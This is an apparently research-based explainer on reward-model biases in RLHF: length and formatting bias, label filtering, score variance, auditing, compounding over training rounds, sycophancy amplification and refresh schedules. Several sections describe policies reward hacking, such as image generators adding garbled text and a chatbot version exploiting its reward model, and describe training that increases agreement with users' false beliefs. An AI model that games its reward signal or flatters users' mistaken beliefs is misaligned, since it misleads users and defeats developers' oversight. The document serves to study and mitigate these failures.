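Even a slight bias toward longer answers in the reward model can have a large effect on the selected pairs. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length, and the reward model measures quality perfectly except that it adds 0.3 to the score for each standard deviation of extra length. If a developer pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers, the chosen one will be longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. This pattern recurs across thousands of prompts, and the policy can learn it more easily than quality. The same applies to bold text and lists, and further training can amplify these biases.

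Turning scores into winners and losers may make length bias worse. ArmoRM was trained to counteract this bias, but Matrenok and colleagues still found a clear link between length and preference in policies trained on its labels with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. SimPO's answers were shorter on average, but the link was just as strong. Policies trained with QRPO, or with REBEL, which learns from the size of the score gap, showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the winner-or-loser label discards ArmoRM's correction. With such a label, a long answer that wins by 0.01 counts the same as one that wins by 3. However, they compared only the best model from each method, and those models had different training settings.

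Developers can limit length bias by choosing pairs of similar length, or by checking that the longer answer wins about as often in the reward model's labels as it does in human judgements. Aiming for the longer answer to win exactly half the time would be wrong if people prefer somewhat fuller answers.

### Filtering labels that already exist

Reward models can also relabel existing outputs. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used reward models to check the labels on millions of public preference pairs, with human judgements as the reference.

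They began with eight rounds of targeted collection. In each, they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people. Where it did badly, they looked for similar pairs to add from a pool of public data whose labels they had not yet checked. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

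8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise.

Each pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight new pairs, while a pair it got right with 90% confidence brought in one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. This focuses the new data on the reward model's weaknesses, but only those that the human-labelled sample reveals.

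The researchers ran two automatic checks on the remaining pairs. In the first, they kept any pair whose existing label agreed with their best reward model and sent the others to the language models. In the second, they trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair only if its label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

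In the first check, a pair passes even if the reward model gives its label a probability of only 51%, so a wrong label gets through whenever the reward model makes the same error. The model trained only on human labels gives better protection, though it came from the same project and was trained on the same kinds of pair.

Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels on the pairs they had discarded. In an early version of the project, this improved the reward model at every stage. In the final version, adding reversed pairs from the 14 million discards raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. They call this version an experimental release. Many of the original labels must have been worse than the filter's.

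### Training a policy or another reward model

The finished pairs can be used to train either a policy, with DPO, or a new reward model. DPO gives quicker results, and in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments it needed far fewer pairs than training a reward model did, but a new reward model can score future outputs.

A model trained on another model's labels can outperform the labeller, as Le and colleagues found when a large reward model learned from a small one's labels. This is less likely when the material is unfamiliar to the labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. A stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the labeller on 11 of the 19. Corrupted photographs are very different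 from text by a new language model, but both are unfamiliar to the labeller, and its labels are less reliable than they appear.

### From best-of-16 to PPO

PPO does not use preference pairs, and a reward model that is good at choosing outputs may be poor for PPO training. The full results from Malik and colleagues show when this happens.

The best-of-16 tests used seven benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction-following and conversation. Across 113 reward models, the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, mostly because of the broad skills. The benchmark's factuality score was the best single predictor, while its tests for staying on topic and for treating equally good answers alike were much weaker predictors. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a few models of similar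 quality.

For PPO, the researchers used prompts from the Tulu preference data and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They averaged scores across nine tasks and reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. The policy's starting score was 54.1. The table groups all 17 reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data includes the Tulu mixture | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
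| Tulu base, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The deliberately poor reward models were trained on reversed labels, and the worst of them ruined the policy. Above that level, better reward models barely improve the results. In the top row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but scores after PPO differ by about one point and don't follow the benchmark ranking. DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, so PPO with a separate reward model was barely better here than the simpler method.

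The results drop again when the reward model doesn't match the policy. A different base model lowered them more than unfamiliar prompts did. The Llama-based models gave gains of at most 2.3 points, while the Skywork-only models lost less. Other reward-model benchmarks were just as poor at predicting these drops.

### What could explain the mismatch

The earlier comparison of reward models trained on both mixtures suggested that the base model, rather than the preference data, explained the difference in PPO performance. Reward models trained on the Tulu mixture alone show the same pattern. A Llama-based model gave a PPO average of 56.4, while two Tulu-based models with the same recipe gave 59.5 and 60.3.

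The Llama models did not misjudge the policy's initial outputs either, since they were better than the others at picking the best of 16. They may have become less accurate as the policy changed. A reward model that starts from the policy's own lineage may represent the policy's outputs much as the policy does, and so stay accurate on them for longer. But the reported figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which should have preserved much of the gain if the policy had improved normally before it started exploiting the reward model. The results look more like the policy failed to improve in the first place.

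The scale of the scores could cause such a failure. Best-of-16 depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO weighs their size against the KL penalty. If a reward model's scores for the policy's outputs lie close together, the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with β lowered to 0.0325 and found the same drop. Lowering β this much is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5, so the result rules out a small difference in scale as the cause, but not a large one.

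DPO labels don't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, and DPO often works well with labels from a reward model whose lineage differs from the policy's. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, DPO with labels from ArmoRM, which descends from Llama 3, raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 27.6% to 42.1%. This fits an explanation based on scale or variance, although nobody has compared these labels with those of an equally good reward model built on Mistral. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that use the policy's tokenizer, because others are difficult to use with PPO, so it is unknown how much worse a Qwen-based reward model would do for a Tulu policy.

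### Why the spread of scores matters

Razin and colleagues tested the role of variance directly. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality and relabelled UltraFeedback with them. For a policy built on Pythia 2.8B, they then trained reward models that differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked everything exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so they first put all the scores on a common scale.

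| Reward model | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
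| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The second correlation is negative largely because the comparison included this artificial model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models.

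For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. In longer runs this advantage disappeared, and true quality could begin to fall. Variance determines how fast the policy changes, but whether it keeps improving depends on the reward model's accuracy, so a short training run can make an inaccurate reward model look better than it is.

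The table also shows that replacing all the older data with the policy's outputs raised accuracy on those outputs by 7 points but lowered it by 13 on other generators' outputs. Replacing 75% kept nearly all of the gain and lowered accuracy on other generators' outputs by only 3 points. A mixture is therefore safer for a reward model that must also score unseen generators.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality did not increase correspondingly. A developer can estimate the variance before training by scoring a few outputs for each of several hundred prompts, and should check accuracy on the same outputs.

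### Auditing the labels

The most direct audit is to have people judge a sample of the labelled pairs without seeing the labels. The sample should come from the final pairs, because selection changes the error rate. In the example with five samples, it fell from 25% for random pairs to 8% for pairs of the best and worst samples. Each generator also needs its own sample, because a single sample across the whole dataset could easily hide a generator with less accurate labels. With 200 pairs per generator and 85% agreement, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to spot a generator whose labels are right only 75% of the time.

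The auditor learns more by separating the pairs by which kind of answer won. If people agree with 90% of the labels when the shorter answer won but only 75% when the longer one did, the reward model is probably overrewarding length. For pairs with answers from two different generators, the auditor can count how often a wrong label favours each generator. Some of the pairs need two human judges to show how often people disagree with each other. Otherwise, the auditor may blame the reward model for pairs that have no clear winner.

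A second reward model can check every pair with little compute. Suppose two reward models are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are right. If the models are still 80% accurate but share a bias that makes both wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and their other errors are independent, they agree more often, on 82% of pairs, but only 86% of those labels are right.

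Independent reward models are hard to find. Liu and colleagues examined the top 20 models on the original RewardBench in 2025 and found that 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A second reward model is most useful as a check on the first when it has a different base model and its training data came from different generators and labellers.

Jeon and colleagues use agreement between labellers to order the training data instead of filtering it. The student trains first on examples where all the labellers agree, then on all the examples, while the method learns how much weight to give each labeller. The student usually ended up giving most weight to the best labeller, without being given any information about which one was best. Averaged over their preference tests, the method beat the best alternative by 33%. In the basic version, though, the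 labellers differ only in their random starting points, so they could all share a bias from their training data.

The reward model can also abstain when two scores are close. In the earlier example, where quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a wrong label depends on the gap:

| Gap between the two scores | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 31% |
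| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 7% |

Dropping every random pair with a gap below 1 removes 38% of them and lowers the error rate from 25% to 15%. Reward models have different scales, so the developer should set the threshold for each one by using the human-checked sample to find the gap above which people agree with the labels often enough.

Abstaining on close pairs can make the next model overconfident when two outputs are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes translation models trained with DPO on clear preferences only. On pairs of equally good translations, these models nearly always showed an overwhelming preference for one of the two. Adding tied pairs to the training data, still with ordinary DPO, brought these preferences much closer to 50%. If the next model will be used to score outputs, it may be better to keep some close pairs than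 to discard them all.

A threshold also doesn't correct for generator offsets. If the reward model overrates one generator by 1.1, that generator's output will score 1.1 higher than an equally good output from a generator it doesn't overrate, and the pair will pass a threshold of 1. A second reward model with the same bias will produce the same label, so people must judge that generator's outputs to find the error.

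## Repeated rounds: drift, feedback loops and when to collect new judgements

A labelling error that nobody finds can grow, because developers rarely train a policy only once. They sample outputs from the improved policy, score them, train again, and from time to time fit a new reward model. Three processes can spoil this cycle:

- the policy's outputs drift away from the pool, so the reward model has to score material unlike its training data;
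- the policy picks up the reward model's tastes, such as a liking for lists, even while its outputs stay familiar;
- a developer fits a new reward model to the old one's labels, and the old one's errors carry over.

New human judgements of current outputs help with drift, and they also stop inherited errors if they replace the old model's labels. They do much less to correct tastes that the labellers share.

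### How a small bonus compounds

PPO with a KL penalty and DPO both aim for the same exact solution:

new policy ∝ reference × exp(r/β).

Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs contain a list, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of every output that does. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of those outputs by exp(1), or 2.72. The odds of a list rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so 54% of outputs now contain one.

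If the developer starts each new round from the latest policy and uses it as the reference, the odds of a list grow by another factor of 2.72 each round, so lists appear in 76% of outputs after two rounds and 90% after three. If the developer keeps the original reference, every round has the same solution and the share stays at 54%.

Three rounds with a moving reference multiply the original policy by exp(3r/β), the same as one round with β cut to a third. Moving the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty even though β stays the same. It also compounds whatever the reward model gets right, which is a good reason to do it. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast any particular run.

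Compounding also makes the bias harder to detect. When 30% of outputs contain a list, 42% of random pairs have a list on one side only, but when 90% of outputs contain one, that share falls to 18%. New comparisons between the policy's own outputs then give little information about whether people like lists, when a developer most needs it.

### Formatting in practice

After biasing reward models towards lists and bold text with a small number of added preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues used them to train Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and they trained it with DPO on the answers the reward model scored best and worst for each prompt. Llama already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the four reward models, including one whose preference data contained no examples of either format. Even with those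 examples filtered out, that reward model still favoured bold text.

They then compared one large round of DPO with three small ones, starting from a policy with lighter formatting. The large round used all 60,000 prompts. Each small round used 20,000, with new answers from the current policy and an updated reference policy, so the reward model scored the same number of outputs in total. After the first small round, the policy used about as much formatting as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts, and after the later rounds it used much more. PPO also led to more formatting than the single large round.

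More labels on the old policy's outputs therefore added little bias, while new rounds added a lot, as the compounding formula predicts. But the experiment changed the outputs and the reference together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They split its score into two parts, and trained one to follow formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it. An uncorrected reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. The correction lowered these figures to 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on the benchmark's hard conversation questions from 71.4% to 64.4%.

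### Why agreement with the user grows

The same mechanism can make a policy more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and worked out when training makes the policy more likely to endorse it. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) At the exact solution, the share that agree changes by

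p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

In the list example, p = 0.3, m₁ = 2.72 and m₀ = 1, so the formula gives a rise of 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the rise small when a policy nearly always corrects a false belief, because there is little agreement to amplify.

When training pressure is weak, the direction of change depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can reverse that direction. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while agreeing answers score −0.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 3 in the remaining case. The agreeing answers average −0.07. Under weak pressure (β = 10), m₁ is 0.994 and training slightly reduces agreement, but under strong pressure (β = 1), m₁ is 1.10 and training increases it. A developer who checks only average scores could miss the increase.

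Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards' tilt towards agreeing answers to the preference labels. They consider pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one in each pair. If a Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences perfectly, the reward model gives agreeing answers the higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the votes and still get the lower average score. For example, if people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of votes overall. The average log-odds are about −0.09, however, so correcting answers get the higher average score.

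To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took a set of factual questions that each included a false suggestion from the user. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. These scores also predicted the results of best-of-N with a different model. On prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher, the selected answers agreed with the user more often as N grew, and on the other prompts they agreed less often.

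The theory also gives the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. When β × ln(m₁/m₀) is positive, the developer subtracts it from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In the list example, the formula gives 0.1, which equals the bonus. The correction needs a detector for false beliefs and for agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved the result but did not train a policy with the correction.

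They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Both Arena and PRISM collect their judgements this way. If the conjecture is right, having other people judge some of the same answers could reduce the bias.

### When the score and the quality part ways

Over-optimisation is easiest to see as a curve, with training pressure along the bottom and quality up the side. Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew the best-known examples in a paper on scaling laws published in 2023. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score's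 gain followed

d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the decline.

Much larger reward models still show the same pattern. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator, using only their Arena image reward model, which has 27 billion parameters and learned from millions of votes. The reward rose throughout training, but the best checkpoint beat the starting model in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later checkpoints did worse. The images stayed about as attractive as before or became more so, but they increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for. With PickScore, a public reward model, the best result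 was 46.1%.

The damage also depended on the generator. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another image model, Ideogram 4, the best checkpoint trained on the Arena reward won only 26.6% of comparisons with its starting model. This happened even though they had added a reward for rendering text correctly, because training could damage that ability. A developer can't assume that an amount of training that is safe for one generator is safe for another, even with the same reward model.

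Ban and colleagues added checks for what votes tend to miss. A language model turned each of the 10,000 training prompts into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object is present. A vision-language model answered them during training, and the share of "yes" answers became a second reward. A third reward penalised unrequested additions, but only on the roughly 31% of prompts that called for strict adherence, since an extra flower or figure may be a reasonable choice on an open-ended prompt.

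After inspecting 205 failures, they also built detectors for two ways in which the policy had been gaining reward without improving. One was adding garbled text, and the other was drifting towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for an illustration. If a detector fired, it cancelled any positive reward from the vote-based model. Avoiding the fault earned nothing. The table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev for two automated judges:

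| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Questions about requested content only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Votes and questions | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with the check for unrequested additions | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with detectors as vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| Average of the weights of the policies with and without vetoes | 66.0 | 57.2 |

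Vetoes worked much better than adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward, which gave the policy one more score to exploit. But the policy trained with vetoes did only about as well as the one trained without detectors. Vetoes showed a benefit when the researchers averaged the two policies' weights, since the two tended to fail on different prompts. Each figure is for the best of five checkpoints, which the researchers chose with the Gemini judge on the same prompts, so the first column is probably a little optimistic.

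Human votes supported the result. FLUX.2-dev's score on Arena's leaderboard rose from 1133 to 1202, which corresponds to the trained version winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Arena's researchers had trained the policy on votes and prompts from the same site, so the higher score is better evidence of improvement for Arena's visitors than for other users.

Combining rewards doesn't help with a fault that all of them miss. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller image generator separately with a preference model, an object detector, a model that checks images against prompts, and a combination of the first two. Every version produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. On 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one sound image, the preference model scored the sound image higher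 only 53% of the time. A prompted vision-language model tuned on about 200 images did so 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference reward raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Reweighting old judgements

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (July 2025) addresses the problem that a reward model fits the outputs it was trained on but not those the policy writes later. It shows how a developer can, in principle, adapt the reward model to the changed policy without collecting new data.

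Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line slopes upwards if most training answers are under 200 words, but downwards once the policy writes 300-word answers. Collecting more answers like the original ones would still produce an upward slope, so statisticians would call the estimate inconsistent.

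The remedy is to give more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

w = [now(chosen) × now(rejected)] / [start(chosen) × start(rejected)],

where "now" and "start" are the probabilities of an output under the current and the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. The human label needs no adjustment, since a person's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on how likely a policy is to write them.

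For text, these ratios can become very large. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio for the answer is about 17,000, and a few such pairs would determine the whole fit. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01 and a million into 1.014. They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

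The method outperformed ordinary PPO at summarisation when a larger reward model provided the labels in place of humans. For Pythia 1B, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%. The method also outperformed PPO when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

However, much of the gain came from moving the reference. In a separate comparison with Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the reference changed scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied by two or three points. With weights so close to one, the evidence that reweighting itself helps is fairly weak. The comparison also shows that moving the reference isn't always harmful. It lets the policy move further from its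 starting point, which helps as long as the reward model remains reasonably accurate.

The method is hard to apply to a pooled reward model because the denominator requires the probability that the original generator assigned to each output. Companies with closed models seldom provide these probabilities, and when data comes from dozens of public sources, nobody may know which generator produced each output. This is the main limitation given in the paper.

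A developer could estimate the ratio with a classifier that separates the pool's outputs from the policy's. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a pool output a probability c of coming from the policy, the ratio is c/(1 − c). But generators are often easy to recognise, as Yang and colleagues' 99.5% accurate classifier showed. If c is 0.005 for nearly every output in the pool, nearly every weight is tiny, and the pool contains almost no outputs like the policy's for reweighting to emphasise.

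### Training a reward model on its own labels

Another way to avoid human labelling is to have the reward model label the policy's new outputs, then train it on those labels. In the simplest version, the developer pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for each prompt and retrains the reward model on these pairs, treating the higher-scoring output as the better one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses this version as a baseline for its own method.

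Using the reward model to label new pairs for its own training adds current outputs but no new evidence about which are better. Every mistake it makes becomes a label that training treats as correct. If two outputs' scores differ by 0.1, the reward model gives the higher-scoring one a 52% chance of winning, but the label records a certain win. Training on many such labels also widens the gaps between scores, and with β unchanged, wider gaps push the policy further from its reference. Using 52% as the label would prevent this, but the reward model would then learn only what it already predicts.

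*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests which biases such labels can pass on. Its pairs exaggerate features such as length, jargon and vagueness. These features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, indicating mild dislike, but +0.36 with reward models' choices. A new reward model trained on the reward models' choices would learn to treat the features as signs of quality.

The off-policy study included a method of this kind, which samples outputs from the policy, adds synthetic labels and retrains the reward model. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings:

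| Task and policy | PPO | Retraining on synthetic labels | Off-policy correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

The researchers had to reimplement the synthetic-label method from its description, which may have put it at a disadvantage. One model's labels can still be useful to another. Le and colleagues' large reward models outperformed the small ones that labelled their training data. The large models could draw on knowledge from their own pretraining, an advantage that a reward model relabelling data for itself doesn't have.

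Developers who can't yet afford new judgements may do better to correct known biases directly. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last layer of a reward model, which produces the score. The method uses existing preference data to learn a direction for each of several listed features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it identifies which features influence the scores most and reduces the last layer's dependence on them. This step needs outputs and scores but no preference labels. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, and by 18.0 points on Arena pairs where style and human preference conflict. The method can remove only the biases on its list, so it is a stopgap between rounds of collection.

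### Collecting new judgements and keeping the old

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described updating their reward model and policy roughly every week. They collected human comparisons of outputs from their latest models, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy, starting from the same initial model each time. They did this partly because the earlier data contained too few high-scoring outputs, so the reward model was poorly calibrated at the high scores that training pushed the policy towards.

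*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the choices in such a cycle over four simulated rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. The policies had 410 million parameters and the trained reward models had 70 million.

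After one round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it held up much better, whichever way the researchers combined the data. Training on all the data so far worked best, while using only the newest pairs, or an equally large sample from all rounds, gave smaller gains. By the fourth round the full set was four times as large, so part of its advantage came from having more data. The sample did slightly better than the newest pairs alone, which suggests that old outputs are worth keeping even when the budget is fixed. Averaging the reward models from different rounds brought no clear benefit at this size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

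The starting point of each policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it had already over-optimised and never recovered. Its average quality score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model had new labels each time. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave intermediate results that improved steadily. These models are tiny and the labeller's standard never changed, but the results agree with the compounding example. Restarting discards the preferences that built up in earlier rounds, along with some real progress.

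Real people change their minds, and products acquire new users. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that allows for drifting preferences by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight. The method kept the losses from outdated data within a limit, while standard DPO got worse. With a half-life of six months, for example, a pair from two years ago would count one-sixteenth as much as a new one. Wolf and colleagues had no reason to reduce the weight of old labels, because theirs stayed correct. A developer can decide whether to do so by having people relabel a few hundred old pairs. If the new labels mostly agree with the original ones, the old pairs deserve full weight, however old the generators are.

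*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, up to April 2025. After each release, Meta's team sampled conversations, had trained annotators compare answers from a set of models, refitted the reward models and trained the next version. They capped any one character's share of the conversations at 3% and filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or emoji count. They also tracked how often such features appeared in preferred and rejected answers, and in the policy's outputs after each stage of training.

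Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured the new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred its answers to the old version's. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a one-week trial with randomly assigned users, regularity of use barely changed (+0.05%) and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as a ceiling, and check whether the win rates on the two sets of prompts diverge. The next three versions did better.

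The exact ceiling of 65% is based on one clear failure, and a real, large improvement in quality could also push the win rate above it. The disagreement between the two sets of prompts is a more useful warning for others, because it doesn't depend on knowing what a normal improvement looks like.

### Knowing when to refresh

A fixed test set with human labels can't reveal drift, because an unchanged reward model has the same accuracy on the same pairs however much the policy changes. The fixed set is for comparing a reward model with its replacement, to check that the new one hasn't lost accuracy on older generators. It should include outputs from some generators that neither model was trained on.

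Detecting drift requires a fresh sample of the current policy's outputs in every round. If the reward model's accuracy is near 75% on 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and about 3.1 points for the difference between two rounds. A drop from 75% to 69% is therefore a reasonable trigger for retraining, while a drop to 73% could easily be chance. Some of the pairs need two human judges to show whether agreement between people has also fallen. If it has, the pairs have become harder, and the reward model may not have got worse.

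Several other signs are cheaper to monitor, and they call for different responses:

| What the developer observes | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on fresh pairs while people still agree with one another | Drift | Collect judgements of current outputs and refit |
| The reward rises but human win rates don't | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint before collecting more |
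| A format becomes more common every round | A taste in the reward model | Compare answers with and without the format, and correct the score |
| People disagree with labels they once gave | Changed preferences | Give old data less weight |
| A new generator joins the pool | Unknown offset | Have people judge a sample before using its scores |

Collecting new judgements on a fixed schedule is a poor substitute for these checks, since a short training run with a weak KL penalty can move a policy further than months of cautious updates. But new judgements take time to collect, so a team that trains continuously may want to gather a small batch every round and a larger one when a check triggers it.

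### What fresh labels cannot fix

New judgements correct a reward model only where the labellers can see the problem. If people prefer answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, collecting more judgements will only measure that preference more precisely. Factual questions need labellers who check the facts, or prompts with known answers. Similarly, the millions of image votes did not stop a policy from leaving out requested objects.

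Fresh labels may also come from too narrow a range of outputs. Once nearly all of a policy's answers contain lists, people comparing those answers can't show that they would have preferred plain paragraphs. If many developers train on similar rewards and their models then supply the next pool, the whole pool can narrow in the same way. Adding outputs from older or differently trained generators helps, as does adding answers rewritten to remove the common feature. Both require labelling effort on outputs that no current policy would produce, so a team that collects only on-policy data will tend to omit such outputs.

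Better labels also cannot determine what the reward should measure. Meta's team wanted people to use its characters more, and seven of the eight versions released to the public achieved that. A more accurate reward model would have helped the team reach the same target sooner, but it would not have shown whether people were glad of the extra time.
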